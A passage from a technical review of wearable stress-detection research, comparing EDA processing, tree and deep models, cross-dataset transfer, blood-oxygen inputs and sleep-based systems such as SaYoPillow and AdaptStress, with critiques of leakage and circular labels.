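| MAUS | 22 | 1,320 | 67% | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

If both classes were equally common and the model were equally good at each, an MCC of 0.74 would mean that it classified 87 percent of windows correctly, and 0.33 would mean 66 or 67 percent. WESAD is by far the easiest of the five datasets, so researchers who test mostly on it will overestimate how well their methods work.

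Liu and Ning first resampled every recording to four samples a second, then z-scored it by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. After this, a person whose conductance ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 microsiemens has similar values to someone whose conductance ranges from 6 to 9.

Next they separated the slow tonic part of the signal from the fast phasic part with cvxEDA, the algorithm that eight of the nine recent studies with such a step had chosen. It treats the recorded signal y as a sum:

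y = t + p + ε

Here t is the tonic part, p the phasic part and ε the noise. The algorithm builds t from a straight line plus smooth, overlapping curves (splines). For p, it assumes that nerves send short bursts to the sweat glands and that every burst produces a response of the same shape, rising fast and fading slowly. It then searches for the tonic curve and the bursts that together best fit the recording. Bursts cannot be negative, and the search penalises their total size because enough small bursts could reproduce any noise. If conductance drifts from 5.0 to 5.2 microsiemens over half a minute and a slammed door adds a bump of 0.4 during that time, the drift should end up in t and the bump in p. The search problem is convex (hence the name), so the algorithm cannot get stuck in a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

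Four test models had an average MCC of 0.407 with the cvxEDA algorithm, 0.352 with sparsEDA and 0.301 with ospEDA, and cvxEDA scored highest for all four. Liu and Ning call this the first validation of cvxEDA on several datasets. The comparison was somewhat unfair to ospEDA, because z-scoring makes about half of all values negative and ospEDA sets negative tonic values to zero. Its tonic part was therefore zero throughout 60 percent of the windows. It might do better on a signal still in microsiemens. SparsEDA is designed to find a few distinct bursts, and it left no phasic signal in 23 percent of the windows.

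Adding a 1 Hz low-pass filter before cvxEDA changed the average MCC by 0.001. The algorithm already leaves most of the fast noise in ε, which is not an input to the models. The disagreement about filters in the 22 studies may therefore matter less than it seems, at least in those that also used cvxEDA.

### Tree models and deep networks

Liu and Ning started with 116 features per window and dropped near-duplicates, which left 84 for the tree models. The deep networks received the signal itself as two series of 120 numbers, one for the tonic part and one for the sum of the tonic and phasic parts.

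The random forest had an average MCC of 0.437 across the five datasets, and boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, had 0.439. The best deep result was 0.425, from a plain network with a single layer. The gap is small, but it slightly understates the networks' disadvantage, because Liu and Ning used scores on the test people to pick the highest of 24 results (four kinds of network, each with one to six layers). On WESAD and MAUS, though, the BiLSTM scored higher than the random forest. The benchmark therefore gives no reason to prefer a deep network for this task, but it doesn't show that deep networks are bad at it.

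Liu and Ning attribute this to the features, which already capture the physiology. A forest only has to learn to separate stressed from calm, whereas a network must also learn what a skin conductance response looks like, using data from a few dozen people at most. Averaging many trees also cancels out rules that fit only one or two participants.

Some networks did barely better than chance. When Liu and Ning merged all five datasets and again left out one person at a time, the forest's MCC was 0.321, while a convolutional network (CNN) and ResNet18, a much deeper network from image recognition, scored only 0.083 and 0.085. The CNN labelled nearly everything as stress, so it found 95 percent of the stressed windows but only 11 percent of the calm ones. Adding layers could cause the same failure. The CNN failed with two to four layers and a transformer with five or six, while the BiLSTM stayed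 stable as it grew from 35,000 weights to half a million.

Liu and Ning suspect a combination of two components that only these two networks share. One is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network using averages from the training data. If a new person's values are generally higher, the rescaled values all shift in the same direction. The other is global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole window and passes the shift on to the final layer. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by removing either component.

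### Testing on a dataset the model has never seen

LOSO holds out one person, but that person went through the same experiment with the same equipment as everyone in the training data, so Liu and Ning also held out whole datasets. In every case, a model trained on one other dataset did worse than a model trained on the target dataset.

Training on all four other datasets together did not solve the problem. On WESAD, the forest's MCC fell from 0.739 to 0.197 and the BiLSTM's from 0.757 to 0.148. The losses were much smaller on AffectiveROAD, where the forest fell from 0.424 to 0.326 and the BiLSTM from 0.390 to 0.337. For WESAD, the best single source scored about twice as high as all four together, but finding that source requires testing on labelled data from the target. The BiLSTM did much worse when trained on MAUS and EmpaticaE4Stress. It scored −0.49 on WESAD, which means that it mistook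 stressed for calm and calm for stressed more often than not.

AffectiveROAD and EmpaticaE4Stress were each the best source dataset for the other. Liu and Ning attribute this to the activities in both datasets, which resemble daily life more than a controlled experiment does. Both datasets also contain recordings from an Empatica E4 wristband, which may have helped.

In one of these tests, Liu and Ning trained a model on MAUS and tested it on WESAD. This is the model from the first section that ranked windows well but labelled almost all of them "stressed". With a sensitivity of 0.952 and a specificity of 0.034, it would find about 310 of WESAD's 326 stressed windows and raise about 1,108 false alarms on the 1,147 calm ones. Fewer than one in four of its labels would be correct, and its MCC is about zero.

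Z-scoring may be partly responsible. In MAUS, two-thirds of the windows are stressed, so a recording's average is close to the person's stressed level and calm windows fall well below zero. In WESAD, stress is rare, so the average is close to the calm level and calm windows are only a little below zero. A threshold that suits MAUS would be too low for WESAD. The other three datasets also have far more stress than WESAD, which could explain why outside models do so badly on WESAD.

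### A second study with more signals

In *Machine learning-based automatic stress detection*, Calza-Metre and Borzì (2026) ran a similar comparison in Turin, which helps show whether the drop was specific to EDA or to mixing devices. Their four datasets were all recorded with the Empatica E4, and they used pulse, skin temperature and acceleration as well as EDA. Three of the datasets are also in Liu and Ning's benchmark, and the fourth, VerBIO, contains recordings of people speaking in front of real and virtual audiences. The windows were 45 seconds long, and the CNN had about 180,000 weights.

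In LOSO tests, the CNN beat the best feature-based model on three of the four datasets, but the scores need to be read with care. Calza-Metre and Borzì call them macro-F1, which normally averages the F1 for stress and the F1 for calm. By that definition, a model that always gives the same answer still scores above zero, yet several of their models scored exactly 0. The scores therefore appear to be F1 for stress alone, averaged over people. Where stress is common, a model that always answers "stress" gets a respectable F1 of that kind. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of that F1, based on the share of stressed data.

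| Dataset | Best feature model | CNN | Best model from another dataset | Always "stress" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD (baseline and stress only) | 0.866 | 0.958 | 0.719 | 0.53 |
| EmpaticaE4Stress | 0.819 | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.79 |
| VerBIO | 0.627 | 0.742 | 0.585 | 0.48 |
| AffectiveROAD | 0.626 | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.66 |

On the driving and office data, no model clearly beats that trivial answer. Six models trained on other datasets scored 0.477 or 0.478 on VerBIO, almost exactly the score for always answering "stress", so they probably gave that answer every time. The CNN's lead on WESAD and VerBIO looks real. The feature models even seem to have had an unfair advantage, because Calza-Metre and Borzì describe selecting features using the labels of each whole dataset, including those of the person left out for testing.

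The CNN was the weaker choice on datasets it wasn't trained on. After training on WESAD, it scored 0.361 on VerBIO and 0.268 on AffectiveROAD, both well below the score of a trivial answer. It contains batch normalisation and global average pooling, which Liu and Ning blame for the collapse in their benchmark. Here, though, the network seems to have missed stress instead of predicting it everywhere.

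Differences in the labels may explain the drop. Hardware cannot, since all four datasets come from the same wristband. The datasets define stress differently, so a model should be expected to lose some accuracy when it moves from one to another. In WESAD, "stress" is everything recorded during the mock interview. In AffectiveROAD, a researcher in the back seat rated the driver's stress on a scale from 0 to 1, and Calza-Metre and Borzì counted a score of 0.75 or more as stress. For VerBIO they had to lower the limit to 0.20, because otherwise some speakers would have had almost no stressed windows.

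### What fine-tuning costs

Liu and Ning also took the BiLSTM trained on the four other datasets and fine-tuned it on data from the target dataset. Fine-tuning raised its average MCC over the five targets from 0.217 to 0.407, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.411 of a BiLSTM trained on the target dataset from the start.

They read this as a sign that the first model had learned something about stress and only needed to adapt, which may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. For each test person, the model was fine-tuned on the labelled windows of everyone else in the target dataset. On WESAD, that means roughly 1,375 windows from 14 people, who each sat through a two-hour session with a mock job interview. A BiLSTM trained on the same data without the other four datasets did equally well, so the earlier training neither reduced the number of labels needed nor improved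 accuracy.

The Turin results support the same conclusion. After fine-tuning on the target dataset's other participants, the best transferred CNN scored 0.935 on WESAD, 0.736 on VerBIO and 0.653 on AffectiveROAD. A CNN trained only on the target dataset scored slightly higher on all three. The transferred CNN did better on EmpaticaE4Stress, scoring 0.784 against 0.743, but this was no better than always answering "stress".

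An employer or a watchmaker would want to know how well fine-tuning works with ten labelled windows, or a hundred, but neither study varied the amount. Peng and Guo's experiment is more encouraging, since 40 seconds of data per phase from the new user helped a great deal, but it used only WESAD.

### Whose average is it?

Z-scoring requires the average of the new person's recording, which a watch just out of the box doesn't have. In *Artifact Annotations Partially Substitute for Per-User Calibration*, Chai, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained a small CNN on WESAD's wrist EDA to distinguish baseline, stress and amusement, always with LOSO, and changed only where the average and standard deviation came from.

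F1 averaged over the three classes was 0.50 with figures from the training participants and 0.68 with figures from the new person's own recording. The network received no labels from the new person in either case, so the second test still counts as LOSO. But the recording includes data from after the window being classified, and a real device cannot calculate a day's average before the day ends.

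Chai and colleagues checked 50 published WESAD studies and found that five reported which data they had used for normalisation. For the other 45, readers cannot tell whether a score describes performance on a wearer's first day with a device or in a situation that never occurs in practice. Liu and Ning report that they z-scored each recording separately, so their benchmark describes the second case. Their MCC of about 0.75 on WESAD would probably be lower for a first-time wearer.

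Switching to a person's own average doesn't always help. On a second dataset, with 26 people who took a stress test and also exercised, it lowered the F1 of the network trained from scratch from 0.51 to 0.49. Chai and colleagues suspect that differences in the signal's range are the cause. Exercise might also matter, because an hour of cycling would raise a person's average for reasons unrelated to stress.

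A short calibration period would be more realistic than the complete recording, but how long one day's calibration remains valid would also need testing. WESAD cannot be used for this because each person took part only once. In *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, which compares familiar and new people on WESAD, Oliver and Dakshit (2025) note that with a single session per person, they cannot separate the benefit of having data from the same person from the benefit of having data from the same day.

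### Seven devices on the same people

The Turin study shows that scores can collapse even when the device stays the same. *Application Level Performance Evaluation of Wearable Devices for Stress Classification*, by Chalabianloo, Can and colleagues, instead compares different devices on the same people doing the same task. Each of the 32 healthy participants wore seven devices at once. Four recorded ECG at the chest, two used optical sensors at the wrist (an Empatica E4 and a Samsung Gear S2 watch), and one used an optical sensor on the finger. Participants rested, did a stressful task, recovered and cycled, and the models classified the data into these four states.

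The ECG devices did slightly better, but most differences between devices were not significant. Adding EDA to a heart signal improved the results significantly, so what a device measures seems to matter more than which company makes it. The experiment took place in a soundproof room, and participants had to avoid large movements during the resting phase. Movement affects optical sensors most, so the differences could well be larger in a kitchen or a warehouse.

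Chalabianloo and colleagues could train a model for each device. A company that changes its sensor after training its model has a harder problem, and there is less evidence on how well models work in that case.

### Larger and pretrained models

Liu and Ning's benchmark may understate how well deep networks can do. Networks need a lot of data, and the largest of the five datasets has 29 people. Liu and Ning also trained every network for a fixed 100 rounds, without tuning, class weights or early stopping. Default settings suit a random forest much better than a network. The CNN in Turin was trained with early stopping and class weights and did well within datasets, although it also used the pulse signal.

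Liu and Ning acknowledge that they also left out self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabelled recordings before it is trained on labelled ones. Unlabelled data are easy to collect because people only have to wear the device. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, collected 29 EDA datasets and pretrained a network called UME on 20 of them, about 20,000 hours from 436 people. They make two distorted versions of a one-minute window, for example by stretching it or imitating a loose sensor. The network learns to give the two versions similar outputs and to give other windows different ones.

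The results for new people are modest. On HHISS, a dataset with stressed and calm windows from 46 people, a simple classifier using UME's outputs had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. The same classifier scored 0.64 using 45 EDA features chosen by experts. Fine-tuning UME left its HHISS score at 0.60, but raised its score from 0.61 to 0.70 on a different task, predicting whether WESAD participants had reported high or low arousal. The expert features scored 0.63 on that task.

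Liu and Ning wrote that such a model had no significant advantage over older methods. In the November version of their paper, Alchieri and colleagues report that the fine-tuned UME ranks significantly above the expert features, but across a mix of tasks that includes sleep and sensor faults. They write that UME does not solve the "cold-start" problem of a new user. They also suspect that the scores are already close to the best possible for predicting these labels from EDA. If so, a bigger network would not help much. UME did work about as well on recordings from two Shimmer sensors as on those from the E4, the only device in its training data.

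Chai and colleagues also tried pretraining on 74.5 hours of EDA from 43 people. Self-supervised pretraining raised F1 on WESAD by less than 0.01. Training the network to find sensor faults that experts had marked raised F1 by 0.08, to 0.58, but logistic regression on ordinary features reached 0.57 in the same setting. More than half of the 0.08 gain remained when the researchers shuffled the experts' marks, so much of it did not depend on the marks being right.

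Pretraining looks more promising for the pulse signal, which almost every watch records. One open model, *Pulse-PPG* (2025), was trained on about 40,000 hours of recordings from about 120 people in daily life. A newer model, *RAE-PPG* (2026), scored 0.948 out of 1 on WESAD's stress task with LOSO. The best competing pretrained model scored 0.008 lower, which is well within the margin of error for 15 people.

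These scores are high for a single wrist sensor tested on new people. But the classifier on top of *RAE-PPG* learned from the other 14 participants in the same experiment, all of whom had to talk during the stress phase and could stay silent during the baseline. Models without any pretraining also did well under those conditions, then failed when they were trained on other datasets. A more informative test would train the classifier on driving or office data and apply it to WESAD without using any WESAD labels.

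## Blood oxygen and heart rate in a wrist-sensor experiment

Many watches estimate blood oxygen (SpO2) as well as heart rate, but none of the networks described so far used SpO2 as an input. The dataset called Neuro in Liu and Ning's benchmark contains both signals. A laboratory at the University of Texas at Dallas recorded it from 20 healthy people, and deep networks have scored from about 70 to 99.8 percent on it. SpO2 probably contributed little to these scores, partly because it barely changes in a healthy person who is awake.

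### From two colours of light to a percentage

Haemoglobin absorbs less red light and more infrared light when it carries oxygen. A pulse oximeter is therefore a PPG sensor that uses both kinds of light, typically at wavelengths of about 660 and 880 to 940 nanometres. Skin and venous blood absorb a fairly steady amount of light, so the device can use the small variation in absorption with each heartbeat to isolate the signal from arterial blood, as *Calibration-Free Pulse Oximetry Based on Two Wavelengths in the Infrared* explains.

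For each colour, the device divides the size of the ripple (AC) by the steady light level (DC). It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (AC_red / DC_red) / (AC_infrared / DC_infrared)

*In-Ear SpO2 for Classification of Cognitive Workload* (Davies, Williams and colleagues, 2021) converts R to a percentage with the sensor manufacturer's formula, SpO2 = 104 − 17R. For example, if the ripple is 0.4 percent of the steady level in red light and 1 percent in infrared, R is 0.4 and SpO2 is 97.2 percent.

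The numbers 104 and 17 come from calibration. Tissue scatters red and infrared light differently, so manufacturers compare R with the oxygen saturation of volunteers' blood samples and fit a curve. *Pulse oximeter bench tests under different simulated skin tones* reports that each manufacturer has its own curve and keeps it secret. The formula above gives 95.5 percent for an R of 0.5, while the typical values in *How Should Oxygen Supplementation Be Guided by Pulse Oximetry in Children* give about 100 percent. A formula made for one sensor can therefore be off by several percentage points on another.

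### Small changes and larger errors

Arterial oxygen saturation in healthy people at sea level is normally between 94 and 98 percent. Blood leaves the lungs almost fully loaded with oxygen, so faster breathing can add very little. A heart rate of 70 beats per minute can double, but an SpO2 of 97 percent can rise by three points at most. It can fall by more than that, especially when breathing stops during sleep, but it rarely does in a healthy person who is sitting.

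The measurement error is large by comparison. *Measuring hemoglobin spectra* puts its standard deviation at about 2 percentage points, even when people keep still and blood flows well under the sensor. Part of this error is a constant offset, which disappears if a model compares each person only with themselves, but other errors change from minute to minute.

Movement disturbs both colours. If movement adds 0.1 percentage points to each ripple in the example above, R rises to 0.5/1.1 = 0.455 and the reading falls from 97.2 to 96.3 percent, even though blood oxygen has not changed. Cold and stress both narrow the vessels in the skin, which weakens the ripple, so a reading could change under stress simply because the measurement got worse.

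Oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin. In theory the effect of skin colour should cancel out, because pigment dims the ripple and the steady level by the same factor, but the cancellation is incomplete. Since a person's pigment stays the same throughout an experiment, it distorts comparisons between people more than comparisons between one person's calm and stressed minutes.

SpO2 readings can also be delayed. Davies and colleagues cite a breath-holding experiment in which a finger sensor responded an average of 12.4 seconds later than an ear sensor. With a delay like that, a change in blood oxygen could show up only after a ten-second window has ended.

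### A memory task with a sensor in the ear

Davies and colleagues looked for small changes in blood oxygen saturation (SpO2) in eight people during a memory task. Every five seconds, four new digits appeared on a screen, and participants counted the odd digits. In the easiest version they typed the current count, and in the hardest they typed the count from three screens earlier. SpO2 averaged 97.4 percent, with a spread of only 0.4 points, and was lower in the hardest version than in the easiest.

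In all eight participants, one of the two harder versions produced either the lowest median SpO2 or the largest fall. This is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because two of the four versions counted as hard and a participant could meet the criterion in two ways. A participant would meet it by chance up to three times in four, and at that rate all eight would do so in about one experiment in ten. The published significance test gives a tiny p-value for SpO2, but it treats nearly 2,000 windows from eight people as independent.

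The proposed explanation is that the brain uses more oxygen when it works hard. But an oximeter measures arterial blood, which hasn't delivered its oxygen yet, so extra consumption should show up in the veins first. A change in how deeply people breathed, or a slight shift of the earbud, could also explain such a small fall.

A random forest then sorted five-second windows into the four versions with 94.2 percent accuracy. The nine most useful of its 21 features all belonged to the group labelled "SpO2", which includes the plain amplitude of the red and infrared signals, and that amplitude also depends on how the earbud sits. Davies and colleagues had shuffled everyone's windows together, and each participant did each version only once, so the forest could score well by identifying which recording a window came from. When they tested on new people, with only the easiest and hardest versions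 to tell apart, accuracy averaged 66.9 percent, compared with 50 percent for chance, and ranged from 34 to 97 percent.

Even a reliable effect here would reflect mental effort rather than stress. Davies and colleagues wanted a task that involved little stress, because they suspected that stress explains many of the heart-rate changes other researchers had attributed to workload.

### The Dallas recordings

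The Dallas laboratory wanted a comfortable alternative to electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *A wrist-worn biosensor system for assessment of neurological status*, Cogan, Pouyan and colleagues (2014) reported distinguishing four stress states from wrist signals with more than 90 percent accuracy. The recordings are public on PhysioNet, an online archive of medical signals, as the *Non-EEG Dataset for Assessment of Neurological Status* (2017).

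Jaloli, Choudhary and Cescon (2021), in *Neurological Status Classification Using Convolutional Neural Network*, describe the participants as 14 male and six female college students with an average age of 26. The devices recorded electrodermal activity (EDA), skin temperature and acceleration eight times a second, but heart rate and SpO2 only once a second. Everyone went through the same phases:

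| Phase | What participants did | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | Rested | 5 |
| Physical stress | Stood for one minute, walked on a treadmill at 1.6 km/h for two, then walked or jogged at 4.8 km/h for two | 5 |
| Relaxation | Rested | 5 |
| "Mini-emotional stress" | Listened to the instructions for the arithmetic | 0.7 |
| Cognitive stress | Counted down from 2,485 in sevens for three minutes, then did a Stroop test for two | 5 |
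| Relaxation | Rested | 5 |
| Emotional stress | Waited for one minute, then watched part of a zombie film for five | 6 |
| Relaxation | Rested | 5 |

In a Stroop test, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the colour of the ink. A buzzer sounded whenever a participant made a mistake.

The researchers read out instructions before every task and had not planned to treat any of them as stressful. But when volunteers heard that they would have to count down in sevens, many reacted so strongly that the experimenter could see it. The curators therefore marked those 40 seconds of instructions as a separate stress phase.

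If the experimenters had not been watching, a program might have learned from 40 seconds of visible stress labeled "calm" for each participant. Their correction is imperfect because they relabeled everyone's 40 seconds, although only "many" volunteers reacted. Some people may also have enjoyed the zombie film. The public files contain signals, phase times and basic facts about the participants, but no ratings of how they felt.

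Later users of the data have to decide for themselves how to classify such stretches. Jaloli and colleagues added the 40 seconds to the emotional phase because the signals looked similar to those during the film. Someone else could reasonably count those seconds as part of the arithmetic.

The label "relaxation" is also doubtful right after the treadmill. The heart needs time to slow down after exercise, so some windows with this label probably show a raised heart rate. Because the order of the stressors was fixed, this problem always affects the rest period just before the arithmetic.

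Signal quality is another problem. *Skin Conductance as a Viable Alternative for Closing the Deep Brain Stimulation* used the EDA recordings of only six of the 20 people, because movement and poor skin contact spoiled many of the others. The spoiled recordings may be one reason Liu and Ning's models did much worse on this dataset than on WESAD.

### Two networks, and no test without SpO2

Jaloli and colleagues trained a convolutional network (CNN) to distinguish relaxation, physical activity, cognitive stress and emotional stress. They used five signals, which were EDA, temperature, heart rate, SpO2 and the overall strength of acceleration. For each signal they added its first three derivatives and a series describing its frequency content, making 25 series in total. The network received windows of 30 time steps, each overlapping the next by half.

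Coser, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *Is Self-Pretraining really useful to improve diagnosis in medical Time Series?*, used a transformer to classify ten-second windows as stress or control. A transformer is a network that weighs every moment in a window against every other moment. They trained some versions from scratch. They first trained others to fill in hidden parts of the signals, then trained them on the labels.

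| Network | Signals | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, four classes | All five | Shuffled windows | 95.1% |
| CNN, four classes | All five, plus derived series | Shuffled windows | 99.8% |
| Transformer, two classes | One direction of acceleration | New people | 74.8–81.0% |
| Transformer, two classes | Heart rate | New people | 69.7–73.5% |
| Transformer, two classes | Acceleration and heart rate | New people | 74.2–78.8% |

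The 99.8 percent figure has the same weakness as Li and Liu's score on WESAD. Jaloli and colleagues shuffled overlapping windows and split them 70/10/20 for training, validation and testing. They said they did this so that each set could include data from all participants. A random forest reached 92.3 percent in the same test, so the task was easy even without a deep network.

They also kept only the first of the four relaxation periods, so "relaxation" always meant the first five minutes of the session. Skin often becomes warmer and damper under a device over time, so the network could have learned to distinguish early readings from late ones. This shortcut might work even on a new person.

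Coser and colleagues used leave-one-subject-out testing, so their lower scores are more informative. About 60 percent of their windows were "control", so a model that always guessed "control" would be about 60 percent accurate. The transformer did better than that, but not by much.

Neither group compared networks that differed only in whether they used SpO2. Jaloli and colleagues compared eight sets of inputs, but all of them included SpO2 because only the derived series varied. Coser and colleagues chose acceleration and heart rate for their single-signal tests because these were the strongest in a preliminary screening. This suggests that SpO2 is weaker by itself, though it could still improve results when combined with a stronger signal.

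Adding heart rate can also lower the score. When trained from scratch, the transformer scored 74.8 to 78.0 percent on acceleration alone and 74.2 to 74.9 percent when it also received heart rate. Heart rate clearly responds to stress and still did not help, so it isn't safe to assume that blood oxygen (SpO2) does. These experiments provide no good evidence that blood oxygen improves stress detection in healthy people who are awake.

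This would be easy to test because the data are public. A researcher could run the same network under LOSO with and without SpO2, leaving out the treadmill phase both times. Otherwise, SpO2 might appear useful only because movement disturbs the sensor, allowing the network to detect walking.

### Exercise is the easy part

Even without any information about stress, an accelerometer can distinguish a person walking on the treadmill from one who is resting. The meaning of a study's score therefore depends heavily on whether the study counts exercise as stress.

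Liu and Ning's benchmark has 702 stressed windows from this dataset, or about 17 minutes per person. The mental and emotional phases last less than 12 minutes, even with the instructions, so the stressed data must include the treadmill phase. Coser and colleagues don't specify which phases they counted as stress. If they included the treadmill, a program that labelled only that phase as stressed would be right for 25 of 36.7 minutes, or 68 percent of the time. That would account for much of the score from acceleration alone. Coser and colleagues suggest that the accelerometer picks up bursts of movement from agitation, which may explain some of the rest.

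Mental stress is harder to tell from rest, because the person is sitting still in both cases and the changes in the body are smaller. No score in the table tests only this distinction on new people. Participants also had to speak during the arithmetic and Stroop phase, so even a score for that phase against rest could partly reflect talking, as it could in WESAD.

A third task is to tell mental stress from exercise. One study in Liu and Ning's survey distinguished running from the Trier Social Stress Test with 95.1 percent accuracy using EDA alone. Both activate the body, so the comparison tests whether a model can identify the cause of the activation, not whether it can detect stress in a person at a desk.

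A watch worn in daily life needs to distinguish stress from both physical activity and rest. Liu and Ning describe systems that first use an accelerometer to determine whether the wearer is moving, then switch to a stress classifier made for that situation. This can keep the system from counting a walk to the bus as stress, but it doesn't improve the classifier used when the wearer is sitting still.

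## Predicting stress from sleep: a sensor pillow and a smartwatch model

Sleep is a good time to look for stress because the sleeper lies fairly still for hours. Two systems use it in different ways. SaYoPillow, a 2020 pillow with built-in sensors, is meant to detect stress during the night. AdaptStress, a model published in February 2026, forecasts a smartwatch's stress score up to a week ahead. Researchers can check a detector's estimate against what the person reports at the time. A forecast is useful only if it beats the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. Neither system was trained on people's own reports of stress.

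### Eight inputs and five levels

In *SaYoPillow*, Rachakonda, Bapatla and colleagues (2020) proposed a pillow that starts recording when someone lies down on it and classifies the sleeper's stress every 15 minutes. When stress is high, the pillow could adjust the room temperature or play quiet music. Much of the design concerns storing the data privately on a blockchain, which does not affect accuracy.

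A table defines five levels of stress by ranges of the eight inputs:

| Input | Low | Medium low | Medium | Medium high | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of sleep | 7–9 | 5–7 | 2–5 | 0–2 | below 0 |
| Snoring (decibels) | 40–50 | 50–60 | 60–80 | 80–90 | above 90 |
| Breaths per minute | 16–18 | 18–20 | 20–22 | 22–25 | above 25 |
| Heartbeats per minute | 50–55 | 55–60 | 60–65 | 65–75 | above 75 |
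| Blood oxygen (%) | 95–97 | 92–95 | 90–92 | 88–90 | below 88 |
| Eye movement rate | 60–80 | 80–85 | 85–95 | 95–100 | above 100 |
| Limb movement rate | 4–8 | 8–10 | 10–12 | 12–17 | above 17 |
| Body temperature (°F) | 96–99 | 94–96 | 92–94 | 90–92 | below 90 |

The table is at best a scale of how poorly someone slept. Its highest stress level requires less than zero hours of sleep, so taken literally, no night qualifies. A core temperature below 95 °F (35 °C) is hypothermia. Loud snoring with low blood oxygen is typical of sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes, so a patient with apnoea would count as highly stressed even without any worries. Rachakonda and colleagues cite medical sources for some of the limits, but mostly as signs of poor sleep, which they expect to lead to stress.

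Some of the data came from overnight recordings of about 5,800 people in a study of heart disease and disordered breathing during sleep. Rachakonda and colleagues used these recordings for six of the inputs and took snoring and hours of sleep "from the literature". They describe no questionnaire, interview or cortisol test, so the table appears to be the only source of the stress labels. Their dataset had 15,000 samples, about 3,000 for each stress level, and real sleepers seem unlikely to have supplied that many at the highest level.

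### What the 96 percent measures

The classifier is a small network with eight inputs, two hidden layers of ten units each, and five outputs that give the probability of each stress level. Rachakonda and colleagues trained it on 13,000 samples, tested it on the other 2,000, and got an accuracy of about 96 percent. They report the same test in the published version.

Heart rate alone illustrates what such a score means. The table labels a night at 53 beats per minute "low", one at 58 "medium low" and one at 63 "medium". From enough nights like these, a network learns that the levels change at about 55 and 60. It then classifies a new night at 62 as "medium", which counts as correct because that night's label also came from the number 62. The score would be the same whether the sleeper was content on holiday or had lost a parent that week. Changing the heading of the dataset's last column from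 "stress" to "fitness" would not affect the score either.

If every sample follows one column of the table, the other seven inputs add no information beyond heart rate. Four heart rate thresholds (55, 60, 65 and 75) would separate all five stress levels, except for values exactly on a boundary. Testing on new people, which corrects the inflated WESAD scores, would not help here because the same rule produces everyone's labels.

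A real night's readings rarely all fall in one column of the table. Someone might sleep for eight hours (low) with a heart rate of 62 (medium) and snore at 85 decibels (medium high). The table defines only five of the 5⁸ = 390,625 possible combinations of eight inputs with five ranges each.

Models have scored even higher on a smaller version of the data on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. This version has 630 rows, spread evenly over the five levels. In *Penerapan Decision Tree dan Random Forest dalam Deteksi Tingkat Stres Manusia*, an Indonesian study, Larasati, Dewi and colleagues (2024) trained on 504 rows and tested on 126. A single decision tree reached 99 percent accuracy and a random forest 100 percent. One would expect scores like these if the rows follow the table.

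Larasati and colleagues also treat patterns in the data as findings about people. They conclude that more snoring, faster breathing and a faster heartbeat indicate more stress, while a higher temperature indicates less. But these relationships were already in the Kaggle data, where heart rate and eye movement have a correlation of 0.94, and breathing slows as body temperature rises, the opposite of what happens in a fever.

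SaYoPillow's forecast for the following day is also a fixed rule, based on the levels detected overnight and the time the person took to fall asleep. If the person spent 80 percent of the night at "low" and fell asleep within 10 to 20 minutes, the forecast is an active and happy day. If they spent 80 percent at "medium" or above and took 35 to 45 minutes to fall asleep, the forecast is mood swings, irritability and fatigue. The rule doesn't cover people who fall asleep in five minutes or lie awake for an hour. Rachakonda and colleagues don't report comparing the forecasts with how anyone felt the next day.

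In *Stress Detection Through Sleep-Based Physiological Signals*, Prayoonpruk, Kozlov and colleagues (2026) reached up to 99 percent accuracy on a public dataset about sleep and heart health. They improved their stress labels with self-training, in which a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, labels others itself and then learns from those as well. This is a reasonable way to train when labels are scarce, but if the test labels were also refined this way, the accuracy would partly measure how well one classifier agrees with another.

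### Forecasting a watch's own score

*AdaptStress* (Wang, Lamoth and Wilhelm, 2026) used real recordings from Garmin Vivosmart 5 watches. The 17 volunteers came from a walking group and a lifestyle programme in the northern Netherlands, and 16 of them completed the study. They wore the watch for 10 to 15 weeks. The median age was 55.5, so they differ a lot from the students in most stress datasets.

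The model forecasts the stress score that the watch calculates, on a scale from 0 to 100. Garmin derives this score mainly from heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV), using a method from the company Firstbeat. The score doesn't use participants' own ratings of their stress. A perfect forecast would therefore match what the watch later displays, and its value to wearers would depend on how well that score matches how they feel.

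Wang and colleagues chose 15 of 22 features from the Garmin app's daily summaries as inputs, covering activity, heart rate, breathing and sleep. They list HRV among the inputs in their abstract, but "HRV" in their feature table stands for "highest respiration value", and none of the 22 features measures heart rate variability.

With five days of history, the model receives 75 numbers, 15 for each day. It first weights the features, so that sleep, for example, can count for more than steps. A transformer then relates the days to one another and forecasts the next one, three, five or seven days. The window moves forward one day at a time. In each round of testing, Wang and colleagues trained the model on 14 people, used another to choose when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining one.

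Two further components deal with differences between people. During training, a second network learns to recognise which participant a sample came from, and the transformer learns to produce features that make this difficult. Ideally, this leaves patterns that people share. The system can also adapt to a new person without labels by adding a little noise to that person's data and adjusting the weights so that the forecasts with and without noise match.

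This second step doesn't always help, so the system uses it only under certain conditions. One condition is that it improved the results for that participant in earlier runs. If those runs were scored on the same test data, the participant's true stress scores influenced the model, which is a form of leakage.

### Errors for tomorrow and for next week

Wang and colleagues compared AdaptStress with six other networks. The best of the six was Informer, a transformer for long time series. The table shows the results with five days of history. MAE is the average size of the errors. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight.

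| Forecast period | AdaptStress, MAE | Informer, MAE | AdaptStress, RMSE | Informer, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.190 | 0.244 | 0.226 | 0.288 |
| 3 days | 0.371 | 0.251 | 0.272 | 0.294 |
| 5 days | 0.386 | 0.245 | 0.283 | 0.285 |
| 7 days | 0.277 | 0.254 | 0.294 | 0.297 |

AdaptStress predicted the next day's stress with a 22 percent lower MAE than Informer. The length of the history hardly affected this MAE, which was between 0.190 and 0.204 with three, five, seven or nine days of data.

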